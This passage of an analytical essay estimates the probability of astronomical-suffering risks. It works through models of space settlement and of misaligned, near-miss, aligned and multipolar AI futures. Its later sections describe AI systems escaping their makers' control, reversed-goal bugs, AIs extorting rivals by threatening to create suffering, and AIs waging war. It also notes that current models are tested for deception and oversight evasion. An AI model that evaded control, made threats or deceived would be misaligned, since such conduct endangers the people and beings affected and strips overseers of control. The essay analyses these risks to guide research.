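| Probability of an s-risk if doom happens (a) | 1% | 60% |
| Probability of an s-risk if doom does not happen (b) | 2% | 20% |
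| Probability of an s-risk when p(doom) is 25% | 1.75% | 30% |
| Probability of an s-risk when p(doom) is 50% | 1.5% | 40% |

If both people raise their p(doom) to 50%, the first person's probability of an s-risk falls slightly, while the second's rises by ten percentage points. Estimating the probability of an s-risk as the same fraction of everyone's p(doom), such as a tenth, would miss this difference because it assumes that a higher p(doom) always makes an s-risk more likely.

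The values of a and b also depend on what counts as an s-risk. Someone who thinks people will stay in control and fill the galaxy with mostly happy minds might set b at 90% if an s-risk means astronomical suffering, but at 1% if it means suffering that outweighs happiness.

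## The arguments used to reach a probability

Nobody has observed a settled galaxy, so people who estimate the probability of a suffering risk rely on general arguments. Four of these recur. Some are reasons to expect astronomical suffering, some are reasons to expect that settling space would add to suffering, and others bear on whether suffering will outweigh happiness.

### Many routes to astronomical suffering

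A disjunction is a claim that at least one of several things is true. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses one to argue that astronomical suffering is more likely than it seems:

1. Suffering could reach an astronomical scale by many different routes.
2. Each route has a small chance of happening, but not a negligible one.
3. The chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen can be much higher than the chance of any one of them.

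Therefore, astronomical suffering of some kind may well occur.

Many routes to large-scale suffering have been proposed. Besides the spread of wild animals, Tomasik suggests that a superintelligent AI might simulate evolution on many planets to learn what aliens are like, or simulate battles in detail while planning for a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds the worker robots an AI might build, and threats to create suffering made to extort a compassionate rival. Tomasik also thinks the main source of future suffering could plausibly be something nobody has thought of.

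Suppose there are ten routes, each with a 2% chance (an invented figure). If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is about 18%.

But the routes are probably not independent. Most of them require space settlement, many require digital minds that can feel, and nearly all require that whoever is in control doesn't care enough to prevent the suffering. Suppose all ten depend on a single condition that has a 10% chance of being met, and each route has a 20% chance if it is met. Each still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now only about 9%. Adding more routes that depend on the same condition could never raise it above 10%.

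| How the ten routes are related | Chance of at least one | Average number that happen if any do |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 20% | 1 |
| Independent | 18% | 1.1 |
| All depend on a condition with a 10% chance | 9% | 2.2 |
| All happen together or not at all | 2% | 10 |

If every route would add the same amount of suffering, expected suffering is the same in all four rows. A shared cause makes a bad future less likely but worse if it comes. The relationship between the routes therefore greatly affects estimates of the probability of an s-risk, but has much less effect on estimates of expected suffering.

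The result also depends on how finely the routes are divided. Someone who split "simulations" into simulations for science, war and entertainment and gave each a 2% chance would raise the total without having learned anything new. It is safer to estimate the chance for the whole category first and then divide it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 1993 paper by the psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter on what they called the disjunction fallacy. People sometimes judge a disjunction to be less likely than one of its parts, for example by thinking that rain on Saturday is more likely than rain at the weekend. One explanation is that they start from the low probability of a single part and don't adjust it upwards enough. The fallacy is a good reason to calculate the combined probability instead of trusting intuition, but it doesn't show that 2% is the right figure to start from.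 Someone who has spent a long time imagining each route in detail may well have set that figure too high.

The same routes could also lead to happiness, since sub-programs might enjoy their work. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts this, but replies that people's ideas of what is valuable are complex, so fewer arrangements of matter would count as very good than as severe suffering. Accidents would then produce suffering more often than anything of great value. This reply won't persuade someone who thinks simple pleasure is as good as simple pain is bad.

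The objection affects only the balance between happiness and suffering. The disjunction argument still supports the conclusion that there will be some astronomical suffering, but it provides little evidence about whether there will be more happiness than suffering.

### The track record of growing power

Another argument extrapolates from the past:

1. As humans have become more powerful, they have caused more suffering to beings who cannot defend themselves.
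2. Evolution, a powerful process with no concern for welfare, also produced vast amounts of suffering.
3. Most of the sentient beings in a large future may be just as powerless.

Therefore, greater power will probably bring more suffering.

Factory farming is the main evidence that human power has harmed the powerless. It did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year, according to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), another essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, suggests that the suffering caused by animal farming may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare over the last few centuries.

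Those gains are the main evidence for the opposing view. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point to declining violence, growing cooperation, and surveys in which most people say they are fairly happy. But they add that reported happiness has risen little, if at all, in recent times, even as people have grown richer. Anthis notes that reported happiness has barely changed since 1972 in one long-running American survey.

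The two records suggest different outcomes because they concern different beings. Humans who were badly treated could often protest, strike or vote, and their rulers sometimes had economic reasons to treat them better, whereas chickens have no way to press for better treatment. The probability therefore depends mainly on whether most future sentient beings will be able to protect their own interests. Anthis lists arguments on both sides. Engineers might avoid giving a digital worker the capacity to suffer if that capacity served no purpose. But as Forethought points out, they could design digital minds that never complain, which would remove the pressure that ended many past abuses.

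Factory farming may also be temporary. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is more likely than not that animal farming will shrink substantially, because people will care more about animals and because plant-based or lab-grown meat may become cheaper. But they also note that meat consumption per person has been rising for more than 50 years. Even if animal farming ended, the next technology might create new victims. Someone in 1921 who predicted steady moral progress because slavery had been abolished would not have foreseen the huge growth in animal farming that was about to begin.

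Another problem with the argument is that humans may have reduced the total amount of suffering on Earth. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, humanity's main effect on wild animals so far has been to reduce their numbers by destroying their habitats. There are about 10^19 land arthropods and 10^11 farmed animals, so a fall of just 1% in arthropod numbers would mean a million fewer arthropods for every farmed animal. If arthropods can suffer, the suffering this prevented could easily outweigh the suffering on farms. But this is no reason to expect the same in space, where settlers would mostly find lifeless planets and could only add animals to them.

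The precedent of evolution has different weaknesses. It is disputed whether suffering outweighs enjoyment among wild animals, and some of the reasons animals feel intense pain would not apply to designed minds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give several of these reasons, which they credit to Carl Shulman. One injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring far more than one meal can increase it, so pain needs to be a stronger signal than pleasure. Animals also escape pain quickly but prolong pleasure, so they have less time to learn from pain. And pleasure has to fade, or an animal would not stop eating. An engineer could design a digital mind without these features.

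The track record gives some support to the conclusion that settlement would increase suffering, especially if powerless minds become common. Whether it also suggests that suffering will outweigh happiness depends on how much weight animals get. The record is also very short, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that relying on it means extrapolating from about 200 years of industrial history to hundreds of millions of years or more.

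### Good intentions

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the future is more likely to be good because people want it to be. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Future agents will have powerful tools and will use them to get what they want.
2. Many of them will want others to be happy, and few will want others to suffer.
3. Minds designed to be happy would contain far more happiness, for the same resources, than is produced by accident.

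Therefore, powerful agents will probably create more happiness than suffering.

One argument compares future agents' preferences with those that people today would have after careful reflection. Parallel preferences are for the same things, anti-parallel preferences are for exactly the opposite, and orthogonal preferences are for something else entirely. There are so many possible goals that one chosen at random would almost certainly be orthogonal. For example, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have no particular wish to make anyone miserable.

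Human values include hatred and revenge as well as kindness, so they are not random. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most people would prefer others to be happy if they lost nothing by it. Societies ban many ways of hurting people but seldom ban helping them, and most of the harm humans do comes from indifference rather than malice.

The claim about efficiency matters because a civilisation might spend far more on minds that do useful work than on minds created to be happy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and only a small part of that goes to the most intense experiences, so a mind designed for happiness might be many times more efficient at producing it. Suppose a civilisation spends 10% of its resources on digital workers, and each 1% produces one unit of suffering and no happiness. It spends another 1% on minds designed to be happy and 0.01% on minds designed to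 suffer.

- If designed minds feel 1,000 times as much as workers for the same resources, there are 1,000 units of happiness and 20 units of suffering, half of it among the workers.
- If designed minds feel only five times as much, there are 5 units of happiness and about 10 units of suffering.

The balance is much better in the first case, even though it contains twice as much suffering. The argument from intention is about this balance, so it gives no reason to expect little suffering in total.

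#### Will anyone be in control?

Good intentions only help if the people who have them can act on them, and competition might favour agents who care only about their own expansion. Paul Christiano replies that evolution will favour patience rather than selfishness in the long run, because altruists who plan ahead will also gather resources and defend themselves. But patience can serve any goal. A dictator who expected to live forever might be very patient, and so might an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible.

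Growing wealth could also help, because people who have everything they want for themselves might spend the rest on others, even if their altruism is weak. Forethought tests this against the behaviour of billionaires. Their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. They may not be rich enough yet, but so far there is little sign that extremely rich people spend most of their money on charity.

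#### Harm without malice

The weakest part of the argument is the inference from good intentions to good results. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that the side effects of slavery, war and factory farming have outweighed the benefits to those responsible, who mostly wanted labour, territory or cheap food. They think even a little concern for digital workers could prevent much of their suffering, because most of it could probably be avoided without losing much productivity. Critics reply that the powerful have often treated the powerless badly for minor convenience.

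Critics also doubt that shared values would be enough to prevent large-scale suffering. Any civilisation that survives and spreads will tend to contain people who favour survival and expansion, and they may accept a great deal of suffering for the sake of those goals. Environmentalists don't want wild animals to suffer, but many would oppose interfering with nature to prevent it. If their successors took ecosystems to other planets, they could create enormous suffering while doing what they thought was right.

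Another objection is that good is harder to produce than bad. On many views, a good life requires friendship, freedom, knowledge and much else, whereas pain is bad by itself. A universe of simple pleasure might then be only slightly good, while one of simple pain would be terrible. An attempt to create a good future could easily leave out some of these goods, and any suffering it involved would still count in full.

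In 2022, five people set out to criticize Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion that reducing the risk of human extinction is good in expectation. They warned that an authoritarian state might be the first to build powerful AI and then preserve its moral blind spots indefinitely. One of the five made the strongest possible case against human survival but still favored survival, reasoning that a future in which AI deliberately creates as much value as possible would contain vastly more value than an ordinary future. A future in which AI deliberately creates as much suffering as possible would be just as extreme, but far fewer people would want to build it.

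The five ended up with credences ranging from 30% to 95% that reducing extinction risk is good, depending on the person and on how the question was put. The person who gave 30% did so for an imaginary button that prevents extinction and changes nothing else, but gave 75% for real efforts to prevent extinction, many of which also make AI safer.

This reasoning about extremes is the best version of the intention argument, but it supports a claim about expected value, not probability. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say they don't necessarily expect most futures to be good, but they expect the good ones to be further above zero in value than the bad ones are below it. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects more happiness than suffering on average, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, but thinks the median future is less likely to be good.

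### How hard is it to reach a very good future?

If expected value depends on a few extremely good futures, their probability matters. *No Easy Eutopia* concludes that such futures are a narrow target. It compares every future with a "best feasible" one, defined as one in the top 0.01% of the ways things could go. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two, and any future worth more than that counts as "mostly great".

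One reason the target may be narrow is that value could be the product of several factors, such as how happy beings are, how free they are and how well society treats digital minds. Forethought illustrates this with a simple model in which each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the average value of the future is only 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth about 0.034. A civilisation that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth also has a value of about 0.03.

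This model describes missed opportunities rather than suffering. Since no factor can be negative, every future in it is at least as good as extinction. A civilisation worth 0.03 might be pleasant but stay in one solar system instead of filling the galaxy with happy people. The difficulty of reaching a near-best future therefore weakens the case for expecting enormous happiness, but is not in itself a reason to expect astronomical suffering.

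Some moral views limit how good a future can be, and count good and bad things separately before combining them. On such a view, a single star system full of happy people might get halfway to the limit, so filling all 10^22 stars within reach could at most double that value. If bad things count in the same way, one star system full of them would cancel half of the maximum, even if every other system were a paradise. If bad things count for more, or if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, an even smaller amount could make the whole future worse than extinction.

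*Convergence and Compromise* asks whether people would find the target anyway. People today agree about many things, such as the value of health and wealth, but Forethought thinks this is partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has them, people who want the most pleasure and people who want their preferences satisfied may want to build very different worlds. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start in the same place will still be close together after ten metres whichever way they go, but even a small difference in direction will put them far apart after 100 miles.

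Trade is a more promising route because it doesn't require everyone to agree. If most people were indifferent to digital minds and treating them well took few resources, a small minority who cared could pay the rest to do it. This answers the worry about side effects well if the minority has something to offer and can enforce the bargain. But bargaining also creates an opening for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care hand over resources. Forethought thinks that carrying out such threats, even on a small scale, could cancel much of the value of the future.

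MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of these arguments, then lowered it slightly to between 5% and 10% after closer study. Like Christiano's estimate of how much misaligned AI reduces the value of the future, this is an expected value, so it can't be converted into the probability of an s-risk.

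### If humans do not settle space, others might

The arguments so far treat the alternative to human settlement as an empty universe. But other settlers might come instead:

1. If no one from Earth settles space, another civilisation may do so.
2. That civilisation would probably cause more suffering than settlers from Earth.
3. Settlers from Earth would keep it out.

Therefore, settlement from Earth might reduce suffering.

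Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people should generally prefer human settlers, because people's values probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain. Tomasik also thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilisation, though he notes that people tend to approve of the values they grew up with.

Tomasik's example, with 1 unit of harm from aliens and either half a unit or 1 unit from Earth, depending on whether humane values stay in control, can be turned into a general formula. If Q is the chance that humane values lose control, the expected harm from Earth is:

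Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5Q

P is the chance that aliens will settle space if Earth does not. If their settlement counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm from leaving space to them is P. Settlement from Earth is better only if P is greater than 0.5 + 0.5Q, where Q is the chance that humane values lose control. The threshold is 0.5 if humane values are certain to stay in control, 0.75 if they have an even chance, and 1 if they are certain to lose control.

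A rogue AI, one that has escaped its makers' control, might cause much more or much less harm than ordinary aliens. Tomasik therefore lets the harm from a rogue AI vary, and assumes that aliens are as likely to create one as humans are. If that chance is 50% and the harm is h units, the two expected harms are:

- Earth: 0.5h + 0.25
- Aliens: P × (0.5h + 0.5)

Settlement from Earth is then better only if P is greater than (h + 0.5)/(h + 1). (Tomasik writes the harm as a negative number, which gives the same thresholds.)

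| Harm from a rogue AI | Expected harm from Earth | Expected harm from aliens if they are certain to come | Chance of aliens above which Earth is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 5.25 | 5.5 | 95% |
| 100 | 50.25 | 50.5 | 99.5% |

Humans' greater compassion always prevents a quarter of a unit of harm, so as the harm from rogue AI grows, that advantage becomes tiny compared with the total. Settling space would then mean accepting a large risk for certain in order to prevent a nearly identical one that might never arise, which makes sense only if aliens are almost sure to come.

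Tomasik is uncertain, but he finds it hard to justify a probability above 75% given how little anyone knows about why we haven't seen aliens. This is one reason he puts the probability that settlement would increase suffering at only about 70%.

Some of the model's assumptions also favor settlement. It assumes that aliens would take everything humans could have taken, but they might arrive much later and reach less of it. If they could reach only 80% as much, the original threshold would rise from 75% to about 94%. If they could reach less than 75% as much, settlement from Earth would be worse even if aliens were certain to come. Humans might also create more suffering than aliens, because they would tend to build minds like their own, which are more likely to be able to suffer. If humane settlement caused 1.2 units of harm for this reason, the threshold would be 110%, so settlement would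 again be worse even if aliens were certain to come.

Settlers could also help animals that already live on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think relieving existing suffering may well outweigh the harm settlers would do. Their rough calculation assumes that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic goals as on opposite ones. Changing 40 to 10, which one critic considers the highest defensible figure, reverses the result.

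Tomasik expects space settlement to increase suffering even if every planet already had suffering animals and the settlers were committed to helping them. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more of that energy could run many times as many minds, and even if only a small fraction of those minds suffered, they could outnumber all the animals it had rescued.

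The argument about rival settlers concerns only whether settlement from Earth would add to suffering. It gives no reason to expect less astronomical suffering overall, since in Tomasik's model somebody causes it either way. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the argument also affects pessimists more than optimists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that aliens will come if humans don't. A pessimist who values human settlement at −10 and alien settlement at −15 should expect −7.5 without humans, so human settlement makes things worse by only 2.5 instead of 10. An optimist who values human settlement at +10 might value alien settlement at +5 or −5. Human settlement would then be worth 7.5 or 12.5 more than the alternative, so the optimist may become either less or more enthusiastic about it.

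If an AI built by humans destroyed humanity, it might settle space itself, as an alien civilization might. The relevant comparison would then be between a future run by humans and one run by the AI.

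## Misaligned, aligned and multipolar AI futures

Sotala and Gloor describe superintelligent AI as both a possible cause of suffering risks and a possible way to prevent them. Such an AI could cause astronomical suffering even if nobody, including the AI, wanted it. They argue that suffering risks are comparable to human extinction in probability and severity, though they give no figures.

How much suffering an AI would cause depends partly on its goals, which may have nothing to do with human values, match them except for some flaw, or match them fully. It also depends on whether one system controls the future or several compete for it.

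### Misaligned AI

The usual example of a misaligned AI is one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would be indifferent to suffering, but it would have reasons to settle space, do research and build a large workforce, each of which could cause suffering as a by-product.

Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest way to steer behaviour, since it exists in a wide range of animals. If so, an AI might build something like it into its robots and sub-programs. They also discuss the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running away, while joy encourages play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. Fear might therefore be more useful than joy to an AI that needs obedient workers for fixed tasks, and those workers might suffer often and enjoy almost nothing.

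Research could be a larger source of suffering. To find out how common aliens are, for example, an AI might simulate the evolution of life on many planets. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay by Tomasik, suggests that such simulations might have to be very detailed because ecosystems and brains may be too complex to predict with simple models. But exactly simulating a planet probably takes a computer at least as large as the planet, so an AI that used a billion planets as computers could run at most a billion exact simulations at a time. It would more likely simulate rocks and weather crudely and living things in detail.

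A simulation that repeated Earth's history closely enough to include feeling animals would contain as much suffering as that history did. A thousand such simulations would easily meet the older definition of an s-risk. A billion would contain about 5 × 10^32 years of vertebrate life, mostly those of fish, which is five times Newberry's estimate of the expected number of future human-years. An AI that could learn what it needed from short samples or coarse models would create far less suffering.

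#### Why a misaligned AI might cause less suffering

A paperclip maker might have little use for minds once its factories were running. Tomasik expects that most of the work would be routine, with simple machines interacting in fixed ways and a few intelligent robots supervising them. There would be no predators, hunger or disease. He cites a related argument by the philosopher Susan Schneider that a superintelligence might have little need for consciousness once it had mastered everything, because human consciousness is associated with new tasks that need attention, while experts do familiar ones without thinking.

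The paperclips made by a misaligned AI would be inert, whereas many things that people value, such as art, games and company, require minds to keep having experiences. A future designed around human values might therefore contain far more sentient beings, some of which might suffer. This argument is weaker for a misaligned AI whose goal itself requires constant, complex computation.

Tomasik compares the two futures using scores he describes as made up. A "rogue" AI is outside human control, while a "human-inspired" AI has goals based on human values. In the table below, higher numbers mean more suffering, and a negative number means prevented suffering.

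| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and sub-programs | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | 10 | not scored |
| Wild animals and simulations of nature | not scored | 3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | not scored | 100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | not scored | 15 |
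| Discovering how to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not scored | −50 |
| Total | 210 | 228 |

Human empathy lowers the score for experiments, but the human interest in creating minds more than offsets this. The 9% difference between the totals means very little. Reducing the score for valued simulations from 100 to 80 would make the human-inspired future better, while leaving out the speculative row about enlarging the universe would make the human-inspired future look much worse, at 158 against 110. Tomasik says that the estimates have "huge error bars" and that considerations he has missed might outweigh all the others.

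The scores also leave out happiness. People might deliberately create vast numbers of happy minds, which a paperclip-maximizing AI would have no reason to do.

### Near misses

Tomasik argues, in an essay on near misses published on Reducing Suffering, that an AI with almost the right goals could cause much more suffering than one with completely alien goals. An AI that maximizes paperclips has no particular goals for minds, but one whose goals do involve minds might fill the universe with miserable ones if those goals are slightly wrong.

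He gives two examples. In one, an AI has a perfect description of human values and instructions to maximise them, but a programmer's missing minus sign reverses the instructions, so the AI tries to create the worst possible future. The more accurate its description of human values, the worse the result. If people had come to care about insects, it would torment insects too.

In the other example, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates have severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik thinks this future would still be terrible, but would contain much less suffering than the reversed one because the AI would not be designing minds to suffer.

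#### A calculation

A reversed goal is especially dangerous when the original goal is to minimise something rare. The universe contains few paperclips, so an AI meant to maximise them could destroy only those few if its goal were reversed. There may also be little suffering compared with what is physically possible, so an AI meant to minimise suffering could, if its goal were reversed, create vastly more than it was meant to remove.

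Tomasik illustrates this by supposing that the future would by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. Giving an AI concern for suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while an AI with that concern reversed would create the maximum. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, giving the AI this concern does more harm than good on average.

The break-even probability is the share of the maximum that the AI would otherwise prevent. If the default future contained a thousandth of the maximum and the AI would remove all of it, the break-even probability would be one in 1,000. If the AI would remove half, it would be about one in 2,000. Nobody knows the default share, and Tomasik gives no probability for a reversal or any other near miss. He calls the calculation simplistic and suspects that concern for suffering is quite positive, at least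 among people who can study these problems, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI's goals.

#### How likely is a reversal?

DiGiovanni describes a sign error that OpenAI researchers reported in 2019. They meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. Such an error might not lead to catastrophe, because a model that constantly does the opposite of what its developers want is easy to notice. To cause astronomical suffering, the error would have to go unnoticed in testing, or appear later, in a system that nobody could switch off.

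Engineers could also guard against it. Tomasik suggests using error-correcting computer memory and having independent teams write the AI's goals so that one team's mistake would stand out. Sotala and Gloor discuss the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal not to give an AI a complete description of human values. Reversing its goals would then not lead it to pursue anything worse than death, because it would lack the information to work out what people consider worse.

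These precautions would do less to prevent the second kind of near miss. An AI with a mistaken idea of happiness might pass every test for a reversed sign. An AI might also give too much weight to some real human values and so preserve suffering that people would reject if they thought about it more. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorian doctors who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams.

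#### Are near misses worse than complete failures?

Reducing Suffering also gives reasons to doubt that near misses are the worst case. An AI that has learned most human values may know to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while an AI built to make paperclips would simulate them whenever doing so was useful. A near-miss AI could also have such a distorted concept of a mind that it would create far fewer sentient beings than a fully aligned AI, and so perhaps less suffering.

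The argument that near misses are worse than complete failures therefore depends heavily on reversed goals and similar errors. If these are too unlikely to matter, it is unclear whether near misses are worse on average. But if a reversal would cause a million times as much suffering as an ordinary failure, reversals would add as much expected suffering as ordinary failures even if they were a million times less likely.

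Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, in which tax revenue first rises and then falls as the tax rate increases. Without any alignment research, a near miss would be very unlikely because AI goals would be nowhere near human values. If the research succeeded perfectly, there would be no near miss either. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower it depending on which side of the peak humanity is on, and nobody knows where the peak is.

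### Aligned AI

An AI can do exactly what people want and still cause suffering that they don't care about. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with society's current values could lock in "our present moral blind spots". The most obvious ones concern animals and digital minds. An AI whose makers cared only about humans might treat its own sub-programs no better than a paperclip-maximizing AI would.

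Sotala and Gloor describe several ways this could go wrong even if the AI's makers meant well:

- **Freedom without limits.** The makers might give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy to use as they liked. Dividing Newberry's four billion reachable galaxies among eight billion people would give each person half a galaxy. If one person in a million used theirs for cruelty, those people would control 4,000 galaxies, each able to hold about 10^34 digital minds.
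- **Haste.** Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling space costs 10^14 potential lives. An AI that wanted to maximise total happiness might take this literally and use robots that suffer, if designing painless ones took longer. A year's delay would cost about 3 × 10^21 potential lives, so the robots' suffering would have to be enormous to justify it.
- **Entertainment.** Players of today's computer games often kill thousands of characters. If ten billion people played similar games and each killed a thousand characters that could feel, there would be 10^13 victims.

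The people who control an aligned AI might also want others to suffer. DiGiovanni notes that sadism tends to occur alongside narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually likely to seek power and good at getting it. An aligned AI would help them keep that power. Many other people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and future technology might make it possible to punish someone for thousands of years.

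An AI whose values covered all sentient beings could be the best protection against suffering. It might run fewer simulations, or choose slightly less efficient workers that did not suffer. If it alone controlled the future, it could also stop others from causing suffering. Sotala and Gloor therefore think that alignment research probably reduces suffering risks. They reason that causing astronomical suffering would go against most people's values.

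DiGiovanni is less confident, and thinks alignment research is unlikely to reliably reduce suffering risks. People with ordinary values might not protect digital minds, and might be especially keen to create new ones. The two positions differ mainly on how far human compassion will extend. Most people oppose cruelty to animals but buy meat from factory farms, which suggests that opposing suffering in principle may not be enough to prevent it.

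People could still change their minds if an aligned AI left them time to think before they settled space. After that, mistakes would be harder to correct, because settlements in different galaxies would be too far apart to coordinate and an AI might be designed to keep its original goals forever.

### Several competing AIs

In a multipolar future, no AI or government is strong enough to impose its values on the others. This would limit both the damage a badly designed system could do and the protection a compassionate one could give. Suffering might come from economic competition, war or threats.

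#### Competition

Competitors may have to give up things they value to survive. Sotala and Gloor mention an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which nearly everyone would be better off if all countries halved their armies and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country wants to go first. Similarly, companies that treated digital workers well might lose business to those that did not.

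The result depends on what makes a worker productive. Bostrom points out that anxious or unhappy minds might work harder than happy ones. Robin Hanson expects copies of human brains to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that competition would preserve this happiness only if economic pressure favored well-being.

People in poor conditions are often happier than outsiders expect, as one study of slum dwellers in Calcutta found. This might be a reason for optimism about digital workers. But the study mainly measured life satisfaction rather than how often people suffered. Competing employers might also redesign digital workers in ways that remove the human ability to find pleasure in hard circumstances.

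Digital minds could suffer on a very large scale even if each suffered only rarely. On Newberry's figures, the Sun could power about 2 × 10^23 digital minds. If they were workers who suffered 1% of the time, an average of about 2 × 10^21 would be suffering at any moment.

#### Why rational AIs might fight

DiGiovanni, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that intelligent AIs could fight for the same reasons rational humans do, even though war destroys things that the two sides could have shared by making a deal. One reason is that each side may not know how strong the other is.

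Suppose two AIs want the same 100 star systems, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 in a war. If the first AI had a 70% chance of winning, it could expect 60 systems' worth from a war and its rival could expect 20. Dividing the systems 70 to 30 instead would be better for both.

But suppose the rival does not know whether the first AI's chance of winning is 70% or 40%, and thinks the two are equally likely. It could offer 61 systems, which the first AI would accept either way, and keep 39. Or it could offer 31. If the first AI's chance is 40%, it would accept, leaving the rival with 69. If its chance is 70%, it would fight, leaving the rival with an expected 20. The low offer therefore gives the rival an average of 44.5 systems, which is better than 39, even though it carries a 50% chance of war. The first AI cannot prevent this just by saying that its chance is 70%, because it would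 say so even if its chance were 40%.

AIs might have ways to avoid conflict that humans lack, such as letting each other inspect their code. That could settle disagreements about who is stronger, but not about what is fair. If one AI thinks territory should be divided equally and another thinks it should go to whoever arrived first, both may refuse a deal that would have been better than war. DiGiovanni notes that separate laboratories might train AIs with incompatible standards of fairness. Training might also produce spiteful AIs that are willing to accept losses in order to harm others.

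A war between AIs might cause astronomical suffering if they used vast numbers of sentient subprograms to fight it, or if one side deliberately hurt beings that the other cared about.

#### Threats

An AI that is indifferent to suffering could threaten to create it unless a more compassionate rival gave up territory. It would have no reason to make the same threat to an AI whose only goal was making paperclips. Sotala and Gloor therefore warn against giving an AI the simple backup goal of reducing suffering, because that goal could make the AI a target for blackmail.

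Suppose a blackmailer would gain 10 units of resources if its victim gave in, and would spend 1 unit carrying out the threat if the victim refused. On average, the threat is worth making if the victim's chance of giving in is above one in 11, or about 9%. Blackmail could therefore be profitable even if victims usually refused. In that case, a blackmailer that always kept its word would carry out most of its threats.

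One reply is that victims should adopt a firm policy of never giving in, because a blackmailer that was certain of this would have nothing to gain. But the blackmailer might doubt the policy, or commit to carrying out the threat before learning about it. Two AIs with unbreakable commitments could then end up with an outcome neither wanted.

DiGiovanni describes another possible solution, called a surrogate goal. Developers would train an AI to care as much about preventing some harmless event, such as the creation of a meaningless pattern of atoms, as about preventing the suffering that someone might threaten to cause. Blackmailers could then threaten to create the pattern instead, and if the AI refused their demands and they carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. This would work only if blackmailers believed that the AI really cared about the pattern, and if the new threat were not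 so much easier to make that they demanded more.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has not estimated the probability of this kind of conflict in any of these arguments. One of the few figures available is a forum participant's guess that an s-risk is a tenth as likely as a multipolar takeoff. The strongest reason to expect a lower probability is that everyone involved would have an incentive to avoid such a conflict, and would probably be more intelligent and have better tools for avoiding it than humans today.

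### When better alignment reduces suffering

The tree below combines these possibilities. All its numbers are invented, and the percentages are overall probabilities.

- One AI, or a group acting together, controls the future: 80%
  - It is misaligned and indifferent to suffering: 40%, with 100 units of suffering
  - It is a near miss: 8%, with 300 units
  - It is aligned with values that cover all feeling beings: 16%, with 10 units
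  - It is aligned with values that cover only humans: 16%, with 110 units
- Several AIs compete: 20%
  - They keep the peace: 15%, with 100 units
  - They fight or carry out threats: 5%, with 500 units

Expected suffering across the whole tree is about 123 units.

Recent evidence informs some of the probabilities in the tree. At the 2026 summit on AI safety, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Researchers also test current AI models for deception, cheating and attempts to avoid oversight, and the results bear on how likely misalignment is. Forecasts of the aftermath of an AI takeover usually concern human deaths, but whether eight billion people survive would hardly affect total suffering if a single star could power 10^23 digital minds. None of this work measures suffering, so there is no comparable evidence for the amounts of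 suffering in the tree.

Suppose that alignment research reduces the chance of a misaligned AI from 40% to 30%. Some of those ten percentage points go to near misses, and the rest are split equally between the two kinds of aligned AI, which average 60 units of suffering. Expected suffering falls by 1.6 units if one of the ten points goes to near misses, but rises by 3.2 units if three do.

More generally, the research reduces expected suffering if:

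s × n + (1 − s) × a < m

- s is the share of the prevented misalignment cases that become near misses instead.
- n is the suffering in a near miss.
- a is the average suffering with an aligned AI.
- m is the suffering with a misaligned AI.

The table shows the highest share of near misses at which research would still reduce suffering, if a misaligned AI would cause 100 units.

| Suffering in a near miss | Average suffering with an aligned AI | Research reduces suffering if the share of near misses is below |
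|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | any share |
| 300 | 10 | 31% |
| 300 | 60 | 17% |
| 300 | 110 | no share |
| 10,000 | 60 | 0.4% |

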